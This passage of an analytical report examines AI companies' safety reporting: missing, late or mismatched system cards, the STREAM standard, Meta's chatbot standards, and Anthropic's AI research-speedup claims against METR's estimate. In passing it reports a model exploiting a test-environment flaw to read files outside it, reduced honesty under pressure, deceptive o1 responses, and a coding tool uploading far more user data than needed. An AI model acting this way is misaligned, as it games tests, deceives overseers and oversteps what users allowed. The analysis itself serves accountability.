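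Neither index shows whether a particular claim is true. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it and must assume that official reports are truthful. A reader who counts disclosures could rate a full description of a poor test about as highly as a full description of a good one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that developers may present a complete report as proof of a rigorous evaluation.

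### What a checkable report would contain

The most detailed remedy so far for one type of test is STREAM, a reporting standard for question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover six matters:

- the threat that the test addresses, and what results would rule it in or out
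- how the testers built and graded the test
- the model version, active safeguards, and methods of drawing out ability
- the scores and their uncertainty
- a comparison with human experts or another baseline
- how the developer reached its conclusion, including any notable disagreement

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Reed and colleagues applied them to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. Each report had something the others lacked, and together they at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. But a single test rarely came close to that. The best-described test in Google's report at least partly met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and the best-described test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23. Seven criteria went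 unmet in all three reports. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

Deciding whether a report meets a criterion takes judgement. Reed and colleagues usually had two people grade each test separately, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. Three reports from 2025 can't show how companies report today, and the researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

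STREAM covers one kind of test, whereas the proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues for NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, covers safety claims in general. They argue that AI research holds safety claims to a lower standard than results that matter less, because readers can usually rerun an image-recognition experiment but not the tests behind a claim that a model is safe to release. The first step they propose is to list every safety claim in a paper and the material needed to check it.

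| Type of claim | Invented example | What a checker needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | "The model refuses 94% of harmful requests" | Requests, judging rules, model version, scoring guide | Requests, graders' instructions, reason for the pass mark |
| Effect of training | "Training cut toxic answers by 80%" | Training settings, the model that scored answers in training, test software, the original model | The scoring model and the software |
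| Expert attack test | "Outside experts found no dangerous help with weapons" | Test plan, threshold and the reason for it, range of questions | Test plan and reason for the threshold |
| Control | "The model resists 99% of attempts to bypass its rules" | The attempts, the written rules, scoring guide, model version | The attempts and the scoring guide |
| Overall risk | "The model poses low risk to power grids" | Scope, method, graders' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and any access for outsiders |

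Authors would publish this material by default. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI institutes would examine the material and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. The trial would take at most five papers per conference. Authors who could not show the material even to the panel would have to narrow their claim.

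The proposal's main weakness is that a company can publish a system card on its own website without a conference's permission. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review and that regulators give reviewed work more weight. Stricter rules might still push companies towards publishing without review. The reply is that readers learn something about a claim if the company can't get it through even confidential review. The proposal would help a buyer reading a launch-day card mainly if using the checklist became a habit outside the conference.

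### Why developers hold back

The more a developer publishes, the more problems its critics can find. In July 2025, a Future of Life Institute comparison found that Claude 4's card ran to 122 pages and reported at least ten biological and chemical evaluations. It found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3. Reed and colleagues could therefore list the gaps in Anthropic's report but had no xAI report to assess. Likewise, CAISS could cite the sevenfold increase only because Anthropic had published it. If readers treat such criticism as proof that the fuller card describes the worse model, companies will learn to write shorter cards. Anthropic has so far continued to disclose unfavorable results. In the summary of its next card, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and that the model had exploited a flaw in a test environment to read files outside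 it.

Developers also write these reports in a hurry, often with several teams testing at once. Some evidence, such as a full set of questions about biological weapons or a detailed account of elicitation, could help an attacker. Publishing test questions also risks contaminating future models. McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers should withhold hazardous details, provided that they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

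The danger of disclosure can't explain every gap. The paper that introduced a test sometimes already gave the number of questions and the scores of human experts, so a developer only needed to copy them. Sample questions are harder to publish, but OpenAI published one in 2024 with the sensitive parts removed. It is even harder for developers to say in advance what result would change their minds, because they weigh many kinds of evidence together and may not trust a fixed rule. Reed and colleagues ask only for an example of results that would have raised the developer's estimate of the risk, and would let the developer revise that example later.

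## Missing, late and mismatched reports at model launches

Companies have launched models with no safety report, or with one that partly described a different version. Most of the known cases date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have since superseded all the ones involved, and some of the companies have changed how they report, but similar faults appeared again in 2026.

### Launches without a report

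Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and told the public that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", but published no model card at the time. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, contrast this with three promises Google had made to governments. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged a report for every major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report would cover safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at Seoul in 2024.

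A Google spokesperson told the reporters on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still hadn't published a model card. The spokesperson also didn't answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. Google had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models, and the Seoul text commits companies to explain how outsiders take part in their risk assessments.

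By July 2025, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 pages long, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google was still calling the release a "preview" and planned a fuller technical report. The label had little bearing on the risk because the public was already using the model, though it may have been an honest description of an unfinished product. People had the model for at least two weeks before they could read the kind of scores that Reed and colleagues later found hard to reconcile with Google's conclusion.

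Earlier that year, OpenAI had also been late with the system card for Deep Research, a tool that carries out multi-step research on the web, publishing it weeks after the launch. OpenAI wrote in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before giving the tool to its Pro subscribers. If so, it had the results and was slow to publish them, which is a milder failure than not testing, but early subscribers could not tell whether the tool had been tested.

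In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In its launch post for developers, OpenAI said the model was substantially better than GPT-4o at building websites. Paid graders had preferred the new model's sites 80% of the time. The two statements are compatible because the Seoul definition requires a frontier model to match the most advanced models, and a model can beat its predecessor without doing that.

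A model can behave badly without being the most capable one available. *GPT 4.1*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that separate work by a team under the Oxford researcher Owain Evans and by the security start-up SplxAI suggested that GPT-4.1 might be more misaligned than its predecessor. Safety scores appeared when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 against attacks written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to well-known tricks, where the smaller GPT-4o-mini did better. The StrongReject score came too late for developers who had to choose between the two models in April.

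xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no safety report when it launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. In an hour-long demonstration, Musk told viewers that the model was "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Nobody on stage mentioned that Grok had spouted antisemitic ideas the day before and called itself "MechaHitler", though Musk had addressed this separately.

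xAI had signed the Seoul commitments. It did not reply to questions about whether a card existed from Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint, which Futurism reported, and pointed out that even the Chinese developer DeepSeek published such documents. Both critics worked for competitors, and Barak's own employer had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier. Still, the complaint was accurate, and Hendrycks's assurance gave outsiders nothing to check.

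Later that summer xAI published a risk framework and its first model card, which AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* found disappointing. The framework said that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI didn't say whether it had met that limit, so readers couldn't check the model card against the framework. xAI continued to publish cards, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) describes tests for malicious use and loss of control.

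### Grok 4.5 and its two cards

The next gap came three months later, when SpaceXAI, formed by the purchase of xAI by Musk's SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. It was the company's first model since going public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Musk calling it "an Opus-class model, but faster", a comparison with Anthropic's Opus line. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reports that the model arrived with no card and no safety results, while OpenAI had a detailed card for GPT-5.6, which went on general release at the same time. The software engineer Addy Osmani, who reviewed Grok 4.5 soon after launch, liked its value for money but wanted more published on safety.

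SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. SB 53, which requires a transparency report, was in force by then. A model card is only one way to provide that report, so the gap alone doesn't prove a breach.

SpaceXAI revised the card on 20 July. The revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* keeps the title and the original date on its cover and adds a revision date, but has no list of changes. Anyone who puts the two versions side by side will find results like these:

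| Result | Card of 14 July | Revision of 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 on WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons | 90.9% and 87.3%, with safeguards | 90.9% and 87.3%, without safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws | 0.0% | 78.1% |
| Grok 4.5 on DeepSearchQA, a test of multi-step search | 85.3% | 38.4% |
| Opus 4.8 on DeepSearchQA | 84.8% | 40.7% |
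| The model that scored 44.0% on DeepSWE 1.1, a coding test | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.2 |

The change to the WMDP description matters most for safety, even though the scores stayed the same. Both descriptions could be right only if SpaceXAI ran the test twice and got identical scores to a tenth of a point. That might happen if multiple-choice questions never trigger the filters, but a mistake in the first description seems likelier. An official would want to know whether the filters were on, because a score taken with them on could understate the model's underlying ability. Both versions describe the model's knowledge as "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold.

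On CyberGym, the first card compared Grok 4.5 without safeguards to Opus 4.8 with safeguards. Opus refused every task and scored zero, as a footnote explained. In the revised card, SpaceXAI took its rivals' scores from their own system cards, using results without safeguards where it could. Grok's lead over Opus shrank from 80.4 points to 2.3. The revision also added two models that scored higher than Grok, moving Grok from first to third in the chart.

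The new DeepSearchQA scores look like a copying error. Grok's 38.4% and Opus's 40.7% are the same scores that both versions of the card give for RelBench, an unrelated test of predictions from databases. The revision says SpaceXAI used its own implementation of DeepSearchQA, but that is very unlikely to make both models match their RelBench scores exactly. Since this change makes Grok look worse, carelessness explains the revisions better than a wish to flatter the model. A customer who relied on either version of the card would have some wrong information.

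### Different versions under one name

A system card published on launch day can also describe a different version of the model from the one released. OpenAI published a system card with its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024. The analyst Dylan Patel complained that, by OpenAI's own tests, o1 was worse in many ways than the preview version it replaced. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the tests had used an earlier checkpoint (a version saved before training finished) and that the released model was better.

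The o1 system card that OpenAI (2024) first published warned only that numbers for the model in use "may vary slightly". On 11 December, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, asked the company which results applied to the released o1. Two days later he had received no substantive answer, as he recounts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.

On 19 December OpenAI added the missing information. According to its revised card, the outside red teaming and the tests under its safety framework had used a near-final checkpoint, while the ordinary safety tests, such as those for refusing harmful requests, had used the released model. OpenAI judged that the checkpoint results still applied because the later training had only improved how the model followed instructions and formats.

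That may be true, but OpenAI uses the framework tests to decide whether it can release a model. Under the rules at the time, it could deploy only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards. Roon had attributed o1's low scores on those tests partly to the earlier checkpoint being worse at following instructions. If so, the improvement that OpenAI considered too small to matter could have raised the scores. Repeating the tests on the released model would settle this, but the revised card includes no such results.

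The missing labels also misled a careful critic in the other direction. On a set of difficult harmful requests, o1 scored 0.92 for safe answers and the preview scored 0.934. Mowshowitz attributed the lack of improvement to OpenAI testing the wrong version, but the later addition shows that this test used the released model, so the lack of improvement was real.

Even the revised card is unclear in places. It reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses" as deceptive, but says that the responses came from o1-preview. The added passage says that tests of this kind were run on the released o1. The card also expressly doesn't cover the improved o1 that OpenAI launched on 17 December. OpenAI did better with its next reasoning model. The *o3-mini System Card* names both checkpoints from the start and says that OpenAI ran every test on the final model except the red teaming and two tests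 of persuasion on people.

In two further cases, a company reported a score for one version of a model but released a different version to the public. The scores measured ability rather than safety, but the fault is the same.

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, measured the released o3 at about 10%. Crouse (2025) explains in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI had used a pre-release version and that the set of problems had changed since December.

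Part of the gap was visible from the start. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, noted that OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch didn't know how OpenAI got the higher score. Glazer suggested that it might have used heavy computing, extra tools or a majority vote over many answers, and he was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that performance from the model. People remembered the 25%, but Epoch's 10% is therefore close to what OpenAI had announced for a more ordinary set-up.

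Readers of the December announcement also weren't told that OpenAI had paid for the test, FrontierMath. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and did so only on the day of the o3 announcement, in a footnote to its paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known the details. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them and promised better disclosure in future. The funding doesn't show that the score was wrong, but someone weighing the score would have wanted to know about it.

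Meta had less excuse for the mismatch in its April 2025 launch of Llama 4 Maverick. In the launch text, which Willison reproduced, Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned that version to please human voters, and it was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

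Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge the answers for themselves (The Decoder, 2025), and it tightened its rules. When the site added the ordinary Maverick, it came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

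Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that LMArena didn't forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But Meta did not say that the result excluded the free, downloadable model. A developer who read "experimental chat version" might have guessed this, but could not have known how much worse the downloadable version would perform.

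The tested versions of o3 and Maverick were stronger than the ones people got, which made the products look better. The o1 framework tests probably used a weaker version, which made the model look less dangerous but also less impressive. This mixed effect suggests that the mismatches came more from haste than from intent.

### Internal rules and promises to customers

A company's internal instructions to staff can also contradict its published safety policy. In August 2025 the journalist Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", to generate false medical information, and to help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what behaviour staff and contractors should accept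 when building and training Meta's AI products (Willison, 2025).

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. It said publicly that these passages were errors and that its policies prohibited content that sexualises children. They seem unlikely to have been a stray mistake, because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to the Reuters text on Global News. A parent who relied on the public policy would have believed that Meta trained its chatbots to refuse such conversations, when the people training them had written permission to allow some.

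ParentsTogether Action, a campaign group, had warned in April that Meta's chatbots could engage in sexual role-play with teenagers. Common Dreams quotes this warning along with the Reuters finding that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reportedly complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on the reported complaint. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Senator Edward Markey reminded Zuckerberg of a September 2023 letter on the same subject. Reuters' reporting later contributed to a Pulitzer Prize, awarded partly for showing Meta's willingness to expose children to AI manipulation, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

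When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, it began keeping user data from those models for 30 days, although it had agreed with several businesses not to retain any. Anthropic said this was to "support our safety work", according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). That is plausible, because a company that deletes conversations at once can't go back to look for misuse. But a hospital that had chosen Claude because of such an agreement would need to know about the change before it switched to the new model.

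The same article reports that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of a tester's data, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed. Musk promised that the company would delete everything users had uploaded until then. The Grok 4.5 card lists Grok Build among the places where customers can use the model, and describes Grok 4.5 as "keeping its user in control". That may be a fair description of the model, since the fault may have been in the software around it. But customers use the two together, and the card has no section on how the tool handles their files.

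### How the cases compare

The table sorts the cases by the kind of conflict and gives the best innocent explanation for each.

| Case | Kind of conflict | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Research | No report at launch | Partial: both companies said they had tested before release, and both published later |
| GPT-4.1 | No card, because of a narrow definition | Good on the wording of "frontier", weaker on the risk |
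| Grok 4 | No report at launch | Weak: only an adviser's word that tests took place |
| Grok 4.5 | Late card, then contradictions between versions | Good for the contradictions, which look like clerical errors; none known for the delay |
| o1 | Half-truth about the version tested | Partial: small changes to the model, and a correction after two weeks |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Half-truth about the version and set-up | Good: the announcement had a lower score too, and the test changed |
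| Llama 4 Maverick | Half-truth about the version | Weak: "experimental" was accurate but told readers too little |
| Meta's chatbot standards | Internal rule contradicts public policy | Weak: senior staff had approved the "errors" |
| Data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | New practice contradicts earlier agreements | Partial: Anthropic gave a safety reason |
| Grok Build | Tool took far more data than the task needed | Possibly a software fault |

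If a company has an innocent explanation for a wrong account, it is less to blame, but the harm to someone who has already acted on that account is the same. A business that bought access to o3 for its mathematics got the model that scored 10%, whatever OpenAI had intended. Some explanations are also easier for outsiders to test than others. Epoch could run the released o3 itself, and LMArena could add the ordinary Maverick to its leaderboard. But nobody outside xAI could check whether it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities before the launch, and Meta's standards became public only because Reuters obtained a copy.

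## One claim in four documents: how fast AI speeds up Anthropic's research

In 2026 Anthropic let an outside evaluator read both the public and private versions of a risk report, which differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A claim about this speedup appeared in four documents between August and November, and people who each read only one of them could have disagreed about whether the company had reached a threshold in its safety framework.

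### A threshold at double speed

AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, so a better model can help build its successor sooner. If this feedback became strong enough, models might improve so quickly that researchers would struggle to fit safeguards to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

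*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in its models' abilities at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

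Because of the words "or expect", Anthropic can cross the threshold before progress has doubled, just by forecasting that the next models will double it. The policy also leaves room for judgement about which earlier period was the fastest and how much evidence makes a cause plausible.

### August: the public and private versions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered the company's models up to mid-July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It rated the risk from automated research as low.

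Anthropic did tell the public that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as quoted by SiliconANGLE. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report, explains that this was partly because models were scoring so close to the maximum on the company's best tests of research tasks that the tests could no longer measure much improvement.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also included Anthropic's central estimate, which was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

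These statements are consistent. If the central estimate is just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, the chance that the true value is above 2 is less than half but could still be substantial. "Not yet" is a fair short answer for someone who has to choose between yes and no, but the public version left out how close the judgment was.

### METR's 1.97

METR, the non-profit evaluator, published its comparison on 5 November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

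The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 1.5%, which makes almost no practical difference. At 1.97 times its old pace, a company makes what used to be two years' progress in less than a week over a year. At 1.3 times, the same progress takes about eighteen months. "Less than 2" is accurate in both cases, so a regulator who read only the public version couldn't tell which was closer to Anthropic's actual pace.

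"Roughly two" might also mislead readers, who could take it to mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A sentence such as "Our best estimate is just under 2, and we may already be above it" would have avoided both misunderstandings and is short enough for any executive summary.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the level of serious danger. In May, METR (2026) had similarly accepted the conclusion of the February report's section on automated research but found the section's evidence inadequate.

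Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold in July matters even if the immediate risk is low. If it did, any extra measures were due from then, but it told investors that it had met the definition only in November.

### What METR measured for itself

The review was part of a larger investigation, published the same day as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff to the work, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

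METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
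| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include or how to treat the difficulty of the tasks. METR found that most of its alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 better shows how uncertain an estimate based on the scores alone is.

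The threshold of 2 is well inside even the narrower interval, so the benchmark data can't show which side of it Anthropic was on in October. A confident "yes" or "no" would have gone beyond this evidence.

Most of the team nevertheless judged, from the scores and other evidence, that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a checkable result. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The figure for all developers was lower, at 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, or because it had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make any later pace look faster.

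METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part at the start. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The published score of 1.9 therefore rests partly on evidence that readers can't see, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

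Bot Mutiny also notes two problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### November: the share prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR finished its work. In the first amendment to its prospectus, filed on 2 November, the company wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the definition in its policy, as Rijo reports. Eight days later, the company said in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than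 on what we have observed from current models".

That wording is compatible with the August report, because Anthropic could believe both that its July models had not doubled the pace and that its next ones would. But an investor who read only the November filing might conclude that the doubling was still to come, while METR had already judged that it had probably happened. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought METR's findings already put Anthropic past the threshold.

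The distinction between expected and observed progress is also less clear than the filing suggests, because a company observes its overall rate of progress, at least in part. Anthropic may have meant that it had not seen its current models cause a doubling, which is a narrower claim than that it had not seen a doubling at all.

### What changed in three months

Some of the change in the claim reflected real developments. By October Anthropic had newer models, including some that it used internally and had not released, and more results from them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one unreleased model that Anthropic seemed to consider more powerful than its best Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that such models make the acceleration much harder to dismiss. Someone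 who looked only at public models could still believe that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the same pace.

The public estimates of the speed-up also rose steadily towards 2 times. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more. The card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and it rose to about 1.9 when METR included internal models.

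Yet Anthropic's private estimate was already just below 2 in August. The figures may not all measure the same thing, and "at least 1.5" doesn't exclude 2. Still, part of the rise the public saw probably reflected a change in what Anthropic disclosed rather than in how fast it was working.

The basis for the claim also changed, from the speed-up so far in the August sentence to a forecast in the November filing. The policy already allowed a forecast to count in August, so a complete answer then would have covered both the current speed-up and the one Anthropic expected with its next models. "Not yet by a factor of 2" covers only the current speed-up.

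METR's report did not necessarily push Anthropic into changing its filing between 2 and 10 November. The order of events fits, but Anthropic had warned investors before METR published anything. It had also spent weeks answering METR's questions, and had the chance to redact METR's text before publication. The filings and the assessment may have drawn on the same internal data.

### Several speeds at one company

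"How much faster" also has several correct answers, because speeding up one stage of research speeds up the improvement of the finished model by less. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. Even if the staff were right, the company's models would not improve 12 times faster, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing power.

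Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to show how large the gap could be. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress, so they must improve more than twice as fast as before. Cotra estimates roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure would be 3 if methods had supplied half of the earlier progress, and 2.5 if they had supplied two-thirds.

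Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better methods, since they also need compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple formula, labour and experiments matter equally, and progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times the labour, and raises this to perhaps 10 because researchers use up the easy ideas first.

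Cotra accepts that this calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. But it shows that a staff member who talks about working ten times faster and a report that puts the speed-up below 2 may be describing the same situation.

| Source | What is faster | Compared with | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report | Research, because of AI | The pace before AI sped it up | Significantly, but less than 2 times |
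| METR | Improvement on well-specified tasks | March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |
| Cotra | Researchers' labour | Labour without help from AI | Perhaps 10 times |
| Anthropic's staff, in polls | Their own work | Work without the best internal model | About 12 times |

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and replaces a nineteen-month comparison period with a single point in time. The change is harmless for most newspaper readers, but it would matter to someone checking the safety framework, which instead uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much as its baseline. If that rate was higher than METR's average for March 2024 to October 2025, METR's figure of 1.9 would be lower under Anthropic's definition.

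The comparison also depends on how much of the gain AI caused. Suppose that overall progress had reached 2.2 times the old pace and that AI caused 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.96 times the old one. Anthropic could truthfully write that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, even though overall progress had more than doubled. The August wording would have allowed this, but nothing in the public record shows that it happened.

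### Eleven months without a filter

Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic corrected an assessment it had made in February. For about eleven months, it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is about 400,000 exchanges a day.

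Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote its first risk report. After noticing it, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk of people using its models to make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

The earlier public documents dealt with a different weakness. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned to reward people who found ways around the filters. Its February report had a section on "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. A reader would reasonably have judged the protection by how hard the filters were to beat, but even a filter that resists every known attack can't block anything in conversations that never pass through it.

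The claim again left out which configuration it described. "Our models have biological filters" could be accurate for the public app and wrong for the contractors' interface. Anthropic's safety staff seem to have lacked that information too, so comparing the public and private reports in February would probably not have revealed the problem. Someone would have had to check the reports against a record of which systems had the filters running.

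The number of exchanges doesn't show how much harm was possible. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, more is known about them, and most of their requests presumably had nothing to do with weapons. But if contractors had sought help with weapons in just one exchange in a million, there would have been 133 such exchanges. Anthropic's rating of "low" depends on who the contractors were and what they asked for, and an outsider would need that information to check the rating.

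### Softened wording, uncertainty or secrecy

The classifier gap makes it harder to argue that Anthropic softened the whole August report. The company volunteered an embarrassing failure and raised its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". thezvi was grateful that Anthropic disclosed alarming information it did not have to, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

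One sentence can still be softer than the document around it. Anthropic had a central estimate of the speedup and a plain statement that the speedup might already be past 2, but it gave the public neither. This made the company look further from its threshold than its staff believed it was. However, Anthropic also left out a reassuring detail, that it thought its estimate was probably too high.

Real uncertainty explains why Anthropic did not announce in August that it had crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote after METR's assessment that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR's wide intervals support this. But uncertainty doesn't explain the difference between the versions, because the staff who wrote the private one expressed the same uncertainty in a few words.

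Secrecy plausibly explains many of the cuts to METR's assessment. Details of how Anthropic improved its algorithms could help a competitor do the same, and McCandlish defended the redactions on those grounds while accepting that they made METR's work harder to check. But secrecy does little to explain the omission of "just below 2", which contains no method for a competitor to copy. Anthropic also let METR publish the figure of 1.97 in November, although it had the right to redact it.

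It seems most likely that whoever wrote the public sentence simply answered the policy's yes-or-no question with the company's best guess and left out how close a call it was. The same kind of shortening turned Model M's 300 attempts into "no harmful answers". This can happen without any intent to mislead, but it fails the test of whether a reader would decide differently after seeing the longer version. An official deciding in August whether to question Anthropic about its research would have had a much stronger reason to do so after reading the private text.

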